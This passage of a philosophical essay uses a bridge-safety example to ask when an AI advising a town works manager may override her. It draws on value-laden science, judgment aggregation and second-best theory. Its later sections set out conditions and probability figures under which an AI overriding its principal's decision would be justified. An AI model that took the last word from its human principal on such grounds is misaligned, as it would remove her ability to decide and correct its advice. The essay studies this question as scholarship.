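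The philosopher Richard Rudner thought the same was true of science in general. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that the scientific method itself requires value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but the evidence for a hypothesis is never complete. Somebody has to decide that it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner sets aside more familiar arguments, such as that scientists have biases and choose which problems to study, because a defender of value-free science can reply that these things happen outside the scientific method or are failures to follow it.

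Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even thought of the question in that form.

One response is to take the threshold from a rule. Scientists commonly accept a result at the 5% significance level, and an engineer can follow a published safety standard. Winsberg replies that following a convention is still a choice, because people can always abandon it and do so when the stakes are high enough. That seems right, but it matters a lot whose choice it is. If the council has adopted a standard of closing any bridge with more than a 0.1% chance of failure, an AI that applies it is using the council's threshold. The AI makes the hidden value judgment only when it picks the threshold itself or applies a standard to a case the council never had in mind.

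### Handing over the probability

Jeffrey proposes that experts stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. He agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, but thinks this shows that it can't be the scientist's job. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify the use, so no single verdict can be right for both. Choosing the strictest threshold would be wrong for the vet. But the laboratory can give both of them the same probability and let each make their own decision.

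"A 0.4% chance that a girder fails under a lorry this winter" is more useful to the bridge manager than "safe" because it lets her apply her own threshold. She can also adjust her action to the probability, for example by setting a weight limit. Jeffrey's skater can't do the same because, as Jeffrey points out, nobody can arrange to fall only part of the way through the ice.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admits that such difficulties may be fatal. Scientists would also find it very hard to put a probability on everything,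 and science as we know it doesn't work that way. Textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a degree of confirmation.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, supports Rudner's point with a real case. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats three doses of dioxin, compared them with an untreated group, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Anyone classifying a doubtful slide may miss a cancer or report one that isn't there. Too many missed cancers make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false alarms lead to expensive, unnecessary rules. One industry-sponsored review of the slides contributed to weaker water standards in Maine. So even the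 raw data contained judgments to which values were relevant, and Douglas thinks scientists can't avoid such judgments by estimating the uncertainty, because the estimate requires them too.

The AI has to do something similar if it reads ultrasound scans of the girders. Some marks are obviously cracks, but others may be cracks or rough metal. Suppose counting all the doubtful marks as cracks gives a 0.8% chance of failure, and ignoring them gives 0.2%. The AI may report 0.4% because of how it happens to treat doubtful marks, and the manager will see only that figure.

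However, the AI's treatment of the marks changes the decision only when the manager's threshold lies between 0.2% and 0.8%. If her threshold is 5%, the bridge can stay open whatever the AI does with the marks, and if it is 0.1%, the bridge should close either way. Douglas also accepts that values play little or no part when the uncertainty is tiny, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of an error. The arithmetic of a stress calculation is an example of tiny uncertainty.

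The form of the advice can also bring values back in. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about weaknesses in Rudner's argument, but thinks that people who advise policy makers can't avoid value judgments, for practical reasons that include the form in which they have to communicate. Suppose the council's risk form has boxes only for low, medium and high. An AI torn between low and medium has to tick one, and its choice should depend on which mistake would be worse.

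### The expert on trucks

Winsberg's objection goes further than Rudner's. Suppose you want to cross a road, see a large truck coming, and ask a friend who is an expert on how trucks move whether you can make it. To say yes or no, your friend has to estimate when the truck will arrive and also weigh the harm of your being hit against the benefit of your getting across. You want the expertise without the wrong values, so you might try telling your friend what your values are.

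Winsberg thinks nobody can do this in practice, because a decision depends on exactly how much one thing matters compared with another. Many proposals for managing values in science assume that the public can give scientists a list of what it cares about, or that scientists can tell the public which values they used. But if you ask your friend to err on the side of saving your life when you cross a road, you haven't said by how much. If your friend has two speed detectors and one gives higher readings, your instruction doesn't settle which to use, unless you would rather stay on the pavement than take any risk.

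There are also far too many such comparisons. The South African alcohol model divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, it could have shown money moving from the poorest tenth to the next tenth, which five groups conceal. Somebody who thinks that impoverishing the very poorest would be terrible has a reason to use ten, while somebody who cares mainly about the lives the policy would save might prefer five, so that this detail doesn't distract from those lives. How much people care about the poorest may also depend on whether the loss comes this year or in thirty years. The number of groups is one of many choices that go into a model.

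Winsberg's last point, the entanglement thesis, is that experts can't fully separate their beliefs from their values even in their own minds. When your friend says "go", neither of you may know how much of the answer came from the truck's speed and how much from a relaxed attitude to your safety. The thesis may well apply to an AI too. A model trained on human engineers' reports could have picked up their caution, or their lack of it, and we might not be able to find out how much by asking it.

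Winsberg seems to be right that nobody can write down all the values that a piece of advice depends on, but the manager doesn't need them all. In one of his examples, your friend values your life at 1,234 times the benefit of crossing and you value it at 1,269 times. He says that you can't work out exactly what your friend would have advised with your values. But under the threshold rule above, your friend would let you cross when the chance of getting hit is below 0.0810%, and you would cross when it is below 0.0788%. You disagree only if the chance falls between those two numbers. The difference in your values doesn't matter when the truck is a mile away or ten feet away.

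Small differences matter more when many choices lean the same way. Suppose an AI makes twenty choices in its analysis and always picks the more cautious method, each time raising its estimate of the chance of failure by 5%. Together, the choices multiply the estimate by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, which turns 0.4% into 1.1%. This is another case of correlated errors. An adviser with inconsistent leanings does less harm because many of them cancel out.

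### Disclosure, ranges and questions

Rudner's remedy was for scientists to become precise about the value judgments they make. Winsberg agrees that this could help a little, because you know to ignore a friend's advice if you learn that their values are wildly different from yours, and you can probably trust it if their values are similar.

But experts tend to disclose the wrong thing. In Winsberg's example, scientists who study Lyme disease appear to worry more about the side effects of antibiotics than many patients with long-term symptoms do, since those patients will try almost anything. One proposal for openness asks the scientists to say which studies they thought poor and which data they set aside, but not how they weigh side effects against symptoms. Likewise, the manager learns almost nothing if the AI tells her which method it used to model fatigue in steel, but if it tells her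 that it treated a failure as 250 times as bad as a closure, she can disagree.

The AI can report a range so that less depends on a single figure. It can run the analysis with the cautious option in all twenty choices, then with the bolder option in all of them. If each choice moves the result by 5% in one direction or the other, the chance of failure runs from about 0.15% to 1.1%. Rudner's argument still applies, since somebody has to decide which methods are reasonable enough to include, and the range will be too narrow if the AI is as overconfident as the programming students. But an AI can repeat an analysis hundreds of times, which few human experts would have the patience to do, so it can find out how much its choices matter even if it can't tell why it made them.

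The AI can also turn the range into a question that the manager can answer without giving an exact ratio. On these figures, she should keep the bridge open to lorries if she thinks a failure would be less than about 94 times as bad as a closure, and close it if she thinks a failure would be more than about 660 times as bad. If she thinks killing a driver would be thousands of times worse than a winter without lorries, she can close the bridge and ignore the twenty choices.

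If her answer falls between 94 and 660, the choices matter, and the AI should involve her in them. Winsberg finds this the most promising approach. The friend who knows about trucks could involve you in choosing the speed detector, since you are the one who will get hit. At the bridge, the AI might explain that it can't classify six marks on the scans, that counting them as cracks would close the road, and that ignoring them would keep it open. The manager can then say which mistake she would rather risk, even though she can't read a scan.

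Winsberg is cautious even about this. Somebody, usually the expert, has to explain the choices, and the explanation can push people towards an answer. It also isn't clear whose view should prevail if the expert and the public still disagree. Winsberg is thinking of scientists who build models for a whole population, and one works manager is easier to consult. But an AI that decides which questions are worth her time has a lot of influence over what she decides, and she may have no way of noticing a choice that it didn't mention.

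Stamenkovic, in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, takes the opposite side in the wider debate and argues that we should minimise, though not try to exclude, the influence of non-scientific values when scientists accept or reject claims. This still requires us to distinguish facts from values. Winsberg agrees that they are different, but says we can hardly ever separate them completely in practice. The town can accept that and still ask the AI to keep its own values out of the stress analysis as far as possible, just as it asks for accurate measurements knowing that none is perfect.

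So the manager and the AI can still list the options together, attach rough figures and find out which disagreements would change the decision. But the AI's technical report may include value judgments. If the AI says that the bridge is safe and the manager says that it isn't, they may agree about the condition of every girder and disagree only about how much risk to lorry drivers is acceptable. The AI should ask her what chance of failure she would accept before it concludes that she is wrong about the engineering.

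## What happens when each party decides its own part

One way to use uneven abilities is through component rights, which let each party settle the questions it judges best. The AI would have the final say on the condition of the bridge, and the works manager on what the town should do about it. Facts and values are often too closely connected to separate this way. Even when they can be separated, component rights can produce a decision that both parties reject.

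### Three judges and one verdict

Legal scholars noticed a related problem in courts. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) retells Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 example, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and he did it.

| | The contract forbade it | He did it | He is liable |
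|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes | Yes | No |

The doctrinal paradox is that the majority's views can be inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent, as they are here. If the court uses a premise-based procedure, it votes on the first two questions, applies the law to the results and finds the defendant liable. If it uses a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the last question and finds him not liable.

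The problem also arises outside contract law. List explains that majority opinions can contradict one another whenever the questions include three or more propositions that can't all be true together, but could be if any one of them were dropped.

Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The chance of a correct verdict is then:

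| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 80% | 70% |
| Only one premise | 91% | 93% |
| Neither premise | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, also finds that the premise-based procedure is better at catching defendants who are liable, while the conclusion-based procedure is better at clearing those who aren't. The choice between them therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse.

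Component rights are a premise-based procedure in which each premise has its own judge. They can produce a result that nobody supports, which is a more surprising failure than the one in the court, where at least one judge thought the defendant was liable.

### A committee on global warming

In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) study groups that give some members the final say on certain questions and also adopt any judgment that all members share. In their example, an expert committee considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, whether there will be global warming if they are, and whether there will be global warming. Half the members are experts on the first question and have the final say on it, and the other half have the final say on the second.

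| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | False | True | False |

The committee accepts the first claim on the authority of one half of its members and the second on the authority of the other half. Together, the two claims imply that there will be global warming, which every member denies. The committee has to overrule either the experts on one of the claims or all of its members on global warming.

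### A bridge that nobody wants to close

The same thing can happen with two parties. Suppose the AI has the final say on whether the bridge deck is overstressed, and the manager has the final say on whether to close the bridge if it is. The AI thinks the deck is overstressed but that a weight limit would be enough. The manager thinks the deck can take the load, but she would close an overstressed bridge because she knows local lorry drivers ignore weight limits.

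| | The deck is overstressed | If it is overstressed, close the bridge | Close the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | True | False | False |
| Manager | False | True | False |
| Component rights | True | True | True |

Their divided authority closes the bridge, although both of them think it should stay open.

The table treats the middle column as a material conditional, which is false only when the deck is overstressed and the bridge should stay open. On this reading, the manager accepts the conditional because she thinks the deck isn't overstressed, whatever she thinks the town should do with an overstressed bridge.

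In ordinary speech, we would mean something stronger, a rule about what to do if the deck turns out to be overstressed. The conflict remains on this reading, because the manager holds that rule, and it requires closing the bridge once the AI has settled that the deck is overstressed.

The ordinary reading also divides authority more cleanly. On the material reading, the manager can't reject the conditional without also claiming that the deck is overstressed, which is the AI's question. If the AI found that the deck was not overstressed and she rejected the conditional, their rulings would contradict each other. The town should therefore give her authority over the rule.

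### Why no division is always safe

The bridge example is an instance of a general result. Dietrich and List call the propositions to be decided, together with their negations, the agenda. Two propositions on the agenda are conditionally dependent if the first (or its negation) and the second (or its negation) are each compatible with some set of other propositions on the agenda, but not both at once. An agenda is connected if every two propositions on it are conditionally dependent. The bridge agenda is connected. For example, "the deck is overstressed" and "if it is overstressed, close the bridge" are each compatible with keeping the bridge open, but not both at once.

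They then consider three conditions on any rule that turns individual judgments into collective ones:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each person's judgments are consistent and cover the whole agenda.
- Minimal rights: at least two people each have the final say on at least one proposition and its negation.
- The unanimity principle: if everybody accepts a proposition, the group accepts it.

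By Theorem 1, no rule for a connected agenda can meet all three conditions and always give consistent collective judgments. Some rule can if the agenda isn't connected.

For any pair of rights, the proof constructs a case where the group's judgments are inconsistent. Suppose one person has the final say on p and another on q. Because the agenda is connected, there are versions of p and q, called p\* and q\*, and a set of other propositions, Y, such that p\* and q\* are each compatible with Y, but all three can't be true together. Suppose the first person accepts p\* and Y, the second accepts q\* and Y, and everyone else accepts Y with either p\* or q\*. Each person's judgments are consistent. But the group must accept p\* and q\* because of the two rights, and it must accept Y because everyone does, so its judgments are inconsistent. In the bridge example, p\* is "the deck is overstressed",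 q\* is the manager's rule, and Y is "do not close the bridge".

Kretz illustrates the danger with a company that must choose among three candidates for a job in technical sales. The first has sales experience and technical expertise, the second has sales experience and communication skills, and the third has technical expertise and communication skills. Each of three departments votes for a different candidate, and any two departments can together insist on a qualification that both their candidates have. All three pairs do so, which means the company has to hire someone with all three qualifications, but none of the candidates has all three.

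The rights can clash because no department belongs to all three pairs. If one did, the pairs could all exercise their rights only if that department voted for a candidate with all three qualifications, and no such candidate exists. Kretz proves that this is the general test. Whenever a set of demands can't all be met, but any smaller selection of them could be, the groups entitled to make those demands must have a member in common, or the rights are not safe. The unanimity principle can be treated as a right that everybody holds together. At the bridge, the AI alone decides about the deck, the manager alone decides the rule, and the two together can insist on keeping the bridge open, so nobody belongs to all three groups.

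Weaker rights don't necessarily avoid the contradiction. Dietrich and List show that the theorem still holds if each person has only a veto over a proposition, provided the group has to reach a view on every question. It also holds if the rights belong to teams instead of individuals, even when a team gets its way only if all its members agree. Letting one party decide both components would remove the contradiction, but the town would lose the other party's better judgment on one of them.

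The theorem generalises an older one from Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In the best-known example, Lewd and Prude share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Each has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. By Lewd's right, Lewd reading it therefore ranks above nobody reading it, and by Prude's right, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But they both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so each of the three outcomes ranks below one of the others.

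### Agreement for opposite reasons

The manager and the AI agree that the bridge should stay open only because each rejects a different step in the argument for closing it. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the town should keep it open.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement shouldn't count for anything by itself. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rapidly modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without endangering it. Mongin denies that an international organisation should fund the bridge just because everyone wants it. He argues that a mere preference isn't a reason, and that the people's actual reasons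 conflict. He doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse, either.

A similar agreement can arise even among people who have the same evidence. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who accept the same range of probabilities but want different things. They can reach the same verdict by relying on different probabilities from that range.

When the disputed points have right answers, we can sometimes go further than Mongin does. Suppose the AI is right about the deck 99% of the time and the manager 80%. The manager is right 80% of the time about whether an overstressed bridge needs to close, while the AI, which doesn't know how the local drivers behave, is right only half the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that, before anyone investigates, each answer to each question is equally likely to be right. Given that they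 disagree about both questions, the AI is probably right about the deck (96%) and the manager is probably right about the rule (80%). There is therefore a 77% chance that closing the bridge is the right decision, even though both of them oppose it.

If each party were right 80% of the time about both questions, a disagreement between them would be no evidence of who was right. Closing the bridge would then be right only 25% of the time, and the town should follow their shared opinion. Dietrich and List argue more generally that when rights are based on expertise, whether to respect the experts or the unanimous judgment depends on which is more likely to lead to the truth. That depends on how competent everyone is about each proposition and on whether their judgments are independent.

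So the theorem shows that no division of authority is safe for every pattern of judgments. But one bad pattern is enough to prove this, and such patterns may be rare. On the figures above, component rights would lead to closing a bridge against the judgment of both the AI and the manager in about one decision out of forty, and closing it would be right in roughly three quarters of those cases.

The pattern could be more common if their errors aren't independent. A manager who would have to close an overstressed bridge has a strong motive to believe the deck is fine. An AI that thinks a weight limit is enough can call the deck overstressed without facing a closure.

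### Ways to avoid the conflict

Dietrich and List describe several special conditions under which rights and unanimity don't conflict. One is deference, which means adopting the judgment of whoever has the final say on each question. If the manager defers to the AI about the deck, she accepts that it is overstressed and, by her own rule, concludes that the bridge should close. The AI may still prefer a weight limit, but the judgment against closing is no longer unanimous.

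One deferring person is enough to keep the group's judgments consistent, however large the group. Her judgments include everything the others decide by right, everything she decides by right, and everything the whole group agrees on, so if hers are consistent, the group's are too. But she must also accept what follows from the AI's finding. She contradicts herself if she accepts the stress figures and keeps her rule but still insists that the bridge stay open.

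Another solution is for someone to be agnostic about the questions that belong to others. The manager could say that an overstressed bridge should close, but have no opinion on whether the deck is overstressed. She then can't say that the bridge should stay open, because that and her rule would together imply that the deck isn't overstressed. Again, one such person is enough, provided the rights themselves can't contradict each other. This may be easier for the manager than deference, because she doesn't have to believe the AI's analysis, only to give up opinions that depend on its being wrong.

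The rights might also concern questions that have no bearing on each other, even given the other propositions on the agenda. Dietrich and List imagine people who each live alone on an island and make decisions about it. Similarly, the AI could have the final say on the bridge's load limit and the manager on the colour of the library's curtains. But Dietrich and List think such cases are rare, and dividing the rights this way wouldn't help with a composite decision, because its components have to combine into one answer.

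If none of these conditions holds, the town has to give up part of the rights or part of the unanimity principle. It could make the rights conditional, so that they lapse when they would produce a result that everybody rejects. With the unequal abilities described above, however, this would keep the bridge open when it should probably close. The town would do better to treat the conflict as a reason to recheck both disputed questions.

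The reason for a right also affects how easily the town can set it aside. Dietrich and List distinguish expert rights, which should help a group find the truth, from liberal rights, where the choice depends on how much weight we give to individual liberty. The manager's authority doesn't fit either description exactly, because the council gave it to her and she doesn't hold it for her own benefit, yet it doesn't depend entirely on her accuracy. The AI's right over the stress analysis does depend entirely on its accuracy, so if the town finds that someone else analyses girders better, it has no reason to leave that question with the AI.

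### Probabilities instead of verdicts

*Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg, 2017; corrigendum 2021) extends the liberal paradox to the pooling of probabilities. The contradiction in the bridge example may therefore not disappear if the AI reports only a probability instead of answering yes or no.

Suppose closing the bridge can be right only if the deck is overstressed. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the deck is overstressed, but only a 10% chance that an overstressed deck would require closure. The manager puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance that the bridge should close at 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. But if the AI has the final say on the first figure and the manager on the second, the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

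A compromise on each component doesn't restore their agreement. If they average their figures, they get 50% for each question and 25% for closure, almost three times the 9% they both accept. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) nevertheless defends a premise-based approach to probabilities, in which a group first combines its opinions about basic events and then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. This approach makes sense for the bridge too, because the shared figure of 9% is based only on the two components, and the AI and the manager disagree sharply about both.

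Herzberg discusses two ways to avoid the problem, similar to those for yes-or-no judgments. A group can limit itself to combinations of opinions in which rights cannot conflict, or avoid agendas on which every issue depends on every other.

### Talking before deciding

The examples so far are artificial because nobody talks to anybody else. In the comments on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an internet forum post about the doctrinal paradox, one reader calls it absurd to have people decide in isolation while somebody else combines their votes. Another thinks people should combine their evidence instead of their conclusions.

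In the bridge case, a conversation might settle the matter. The AI shows the manager its stress analysis and she accepts it. She tells the AI that the drivers ignore weight limits, and it accepts that too. Both now want to close the bridge, so component rights and unanimity give the same answer.

Discussion can also correct a mistake that component rights would leave in place, because the party with better judgment about a component may not have all the information about it. Suppose the manager doubts the analysis because she remembers contractors strengthening the deck some years ago, work that nobody added to the drawings. The AI's error would close the bridge if it exercised its right, but if it asks why she disagrees, it can redo the analysis.

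The manager and the AI should discuss the deck and the rule before they compare conclusions. If they begin with the conclusion, they will find that they both want to keep the bridge open and may see no reason to continue. Each could also write down its answers before they talk, so that neither adjusts them to fit a conclusion it has already heard.

Sometimes people can correct a shared mistake just by learning each other's opinions. Mongin shows this with two people who draw balls from an urn. In a version for the bridge, the deck is level if both supports have sunk equally or if neither has, but tilts if only one has. Each support has a 5% chance of having sunk. The AI has checked the east support and found that it has sunk, and the manager has found the same about the west one. Each therefore thinks there is a 95% chance that the deck tilts, when in fact it is level. But if each knows which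 support the other checked, and hears that the other also expects a tilt, each can work out that both supports have sunk and the deck is level. Mongin conjectures that in some more complicated cases, no fixed number of such exchanges would be enough.

Sharing the evidence is usually simpler, but it has limits. Another reader of the forum post objects that people will draw the same conclusion from the same evidence only if they share hypotheses and models of how the evidence arose. The manager may also have knowledge that she can't put into words, and every handover takes time and loses some information. If the two still disagree after talking, the theorem applies to the judgments they still hold.

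Discussion can also remove the conflict in the wrong way. Suppose the AI's fluent report persuades the manager that the deck is overstressed and that a weight limit would be enough. She and the AI now agree, and the bridge stays open with a sign that the lorry drivers will ignore. She was right to defer to the AI about the deck, but the AI should have deferred to her about how the drivers would behave.

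## Must the AI be better at every part?

An AI can make the better decision without being better at every part of it, and being better at every part does not guarantee a better decision. The every-part condition is the strictest requirement for an override, but it sounds like ordinary caution. Under component rights, the works manager keeps the last word on some part of the decision. An AI that overrides her takes the last word on the whole decision, so it is natural to demand more of it.

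### The conditions stated exactly

Let aᵢ be the chance that the AI is right about component i, and hᵢ the chance that the principal is. Let D be the set of components on which the two give different answers.

- Every-part condition: the AI may override only if aᵢ > hᵢ for every component.
- Disputed-part condition: the AI may override only if aᵢ > hᵢ for every component in D.
- Whole-decision condition: the AI may override only if its decision is more likely to be right than the principal's, given all the evidence about the case, including the fact that they disagree.

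An AI that meets the every-part condition also meets the disputed-part condition, because D contains only some of the components. Neither condition guarantees that the AI's decision as a whole is more likely to be right. All three conditions are also only minimums, since meeting them would still leave open Estlund's question of what makes the AI boss.

The whole-decision condition needs a small change when one mistake would be worse than the other. Suppose that rightly overriding the manager would spare the town 10 points of harm, and wrongly overriding her would add 40. If the AI is 60% likely to be right, the expected result of overriding is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10. The AI would have to be more than 80% likely to be right for overriding her to reduce the expected harm.

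### The argument for the every-part condition

The argument has two premises:

1. A decision is no better than its weakest part.
2. An AI that overrides its principal replaces her judgment on all the parts.

According to this argument, the AI must be better at every part of a decision, because being worse at one part could make the whole decision worse.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because even in a weakest-link structure the AI's worst component only has to be good enough to keep its whole decision better than the manager's. Suppose she has told the AI enough about the district to raise its accuracy on local context from 0.40 to 0.85, while its accuracy on facts, technique and values is still 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. Her accuracy is 0.90 on local context and 0.80 on each of the other three. The AI is worse than she is at local context, but its weakest component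 (0.85) is better than her weakest (0.80), so its decision is better under the minimum rule. Under the product rule it is much better, at 0.79 against 0.46.

The first premise is also false of compensatory structures, where the components of a decision add up. There, the AI that scored 0.40 on local context still did slightly better overall than the manager, although she was twice as good at that component.

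The second premise is mistaken because rejecting the manager's decision doesn't require rejecting every judgment behind it. An AI can reject her decision to wait and still accept her view of the contractor, her estimate of how the lorry drivers behave and her opinion of how bad a closure would be. Its own weak judgment of local context then doesn't affect the result. John Stuart Mill describes an override of this kind in *On Liberty*. An officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill thinks the officer may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The officer corrects only the man's judgment about whether the bridge will hold, and doesn't have to know better than the man why it is worth getting to the other side.

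The AI can use the manager's judgments only if it has access to them and can identify where she is the better judge. It may get this wrong, but on the original figures its decisions would be worse than hers on average only if it wrongly relied on its own view of local context in more than about nine cases out of ten.

The AI's weakness may also not matter even if it borrows nothing. Suppose it has a poor record on local context but agrees with the manager that the dairy has no other road, and they disagree only about the girders. If they are both wrong about the dairy, both decisions contain the same mistake, so the AI's poor record is no reason to prefer hers. The AI may also be weak on a part that can't change the choice. In the earlier comparison of repairing, waiting and limiting loads, no view about the leaking library roof would have changed which option was best. An AI much worse than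 the manager at judging library roofs would fail the every-part condition, but its recommendation would be just as good.

Whether an AI meets the condition also depends on how finely we divide the decision. If it has an independent 90% chance of being better at each component, it has a 35% chance of being better at all of ten components and about a 0.5% chance of being better at all of fifty. People would fail such a test too. The council could never replace the manager with a more experienced engineer, because the manager would always know some street better.

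### Better at both parts and wrong about the whole

Suppose the AI is better at every part. In a simpler bridge example, the town can pay 9 for a repair or do nothing and risk a failure. The amounts are in money, so every figure has a true value.

| Whose figures | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 100 | 10 | Repair |
| The manager | 20% | 50 | 10 | Repair |
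| The AI | 12% | 60 | 7.2 | Don't repair |
| The AI's chance and the manager's loss | 12% | 50 | 6 | Don't repair |
| The true chance and the manager's loss | 10% | 50 | 5 | Don't repair |

The AI's estimates of both the chance and the loss are closer to the truth than the manager's, but it makes the wrong choice and she makes the right one. She puts the chance at double its true value and the loss at half, so her errors cancel and her expected loss is correct. The AI puts the chance a fifth too high and the loss two fifths too low, so its expected loss is 28% too low.

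Giving each component to whoever judges it better doesn't help, because the AI judges both better. Correcting only one of the manager's figures makes her decision worse. If she learns the exact chance of failure but still puts the loss at 50, her estimate of the expected loss falls to 5 and she leaves the bridge alone. As long as she believes the loss is 50, the most useful figure for the chance of failure is 20%, even though it is false.

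The manager may have been lucky. If errors in the parts are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, smaller errors lead to better decisions in the long run. But errors can also offset each other systematically. An experienced manager has seen how her decisions turned out, but nobody has ever shown her the true chance of failure and the true loss separately. She could easily have developed habits that misjudge both parts in ways that cancel out. Suppose her errors on the two parts each have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of −0.9. The error in her expected loss then has a standard deviation of only 0.31. If the AI's errors on the two parts are independent and each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in its expected loss has a standard deviation of 0.42. The manager's errors on each part are more than twice as large as the AI's, but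 her estimate of the expected loss is more accurate on average.

Engineers have met the same problem in machines. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one machine-learning model in a system can make the models that rely on its output perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. The paper reports such self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examines a system that writes captions for pictures. Even with a corrected list of the activities in a picture, its language model could produce nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". Fixing the final component, which ranks the possible captions, improved the system by 27%. That was more than any other single fix, and the system's designers hadn't expected it.

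Economists know a general version of this as the theory of the second best. Lipsey and Lancaster proved in 1956 that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the Paretian conditions, the others are in general "no longer desirable", even though they are still attainable. These are the conditions for an economy in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. One of them is that prices equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Before 1956, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), economists generally thought that governments should meet the conditions wherever they could, even if other parts of the economy didn't meet them. Similarly, if the manager's figure for the loss is wrong and she won't change it, the accurate figure for the chance is no longer the best one for her to use.

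The theorem doesn't depend on prices and markets. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, David Wiens separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and shows how to apply it elsewhere. But Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem concerns quantities that trade off against each other and aren't separable, which roughly means that the value of more of one depends on how much there is of the others. If the quantities are separable and more of each is always better, we should still get as close to the ideal as we can. So in a compensatory structure, where each component adds its own share, improving one part with the others fixed improves the whole. In the bridge case, the value of an accurate figure for the chance depends on the figure for the loss, so making only the first more accurate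 may not improve the decision.

What should an AI do if it knows that its estimates are more accurate than the manager's, but not whether her errors cancel? In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey recommends leaving policy as it is when policy makers can't tell which direction would be an improvement, though he denies that the theorem tells them to do nothing until they have worked out the best possible arrangement. Suppose harm grows with the square of the distance from the best setting of some policy, and the present setting is 3 units away. A step of 1 unit in the right direction reduces the harm from 9 to 4, a gain of 5. A step of 1 unit in the wrong direction increases it from 9 to 16, a loss of 7. If the two are equally likely, moving makes things worse on average.

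An AI can usually also look at how the manager's past decisions turned out. If those decisions went well even though her estimates of the parts were poor, her errors probably offset each other, and the AI should be slow to conclude that its better estimates will lead to a better decision.

### Where the disagreement lies

When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the question and h the principal's, and suppose their errors are independent. The AI is right and the principal wrong with probability a(1 − h). The principal is right and the AI wrong with probability h(1 − a). They disagree only in these two situations, so

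P(AI right given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

For the girders, with 0.99 against 0.80, this is 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.008), or 96%. For local context, with 0.40 against 0.80, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48), or 14%. The same AI, disagreeing with the same manager, is almost certainly right in one dispute and probably wrong in the other. (An accuracy of 0.40 on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin, which could happen if the files are systematically misleading. With an accuracy of 0.60, the AI would still be right in only 27% of disputes about local context.)

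This is why overall records can mislead. Under the product rule, the manager makes the right decision slightly more often than the AI. But if they disagree only about the girders, the AI's decision is much more likely to be right. If they disagree only about local context, the manager's is, even though the AI has the higher average across the components.

Sometimes the AI knows only that the manager has rejected its plan. Suppose the disagreement is about either the girders or local context, but not both. The AI makes so many mistakes about local context that they disagree about it far more often, so there is an 83% chance that this dispute is about local context. Overall, the AI has only a 28% chance of being right. If it asks her what she thinks the plan gets wrong, that figure would rise to 96% if her answer is the girders and fall to 14% if it is local context.

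Whether the errors are independent matters little. If both parties rely on the same faulty drawing, they will usually be wrong together and so won't disagree. No matter how the errors overlap, the AI's chance of being right stays between 95% and 100% in disputes about the girders and between 0% and 25% in disputes about local context.

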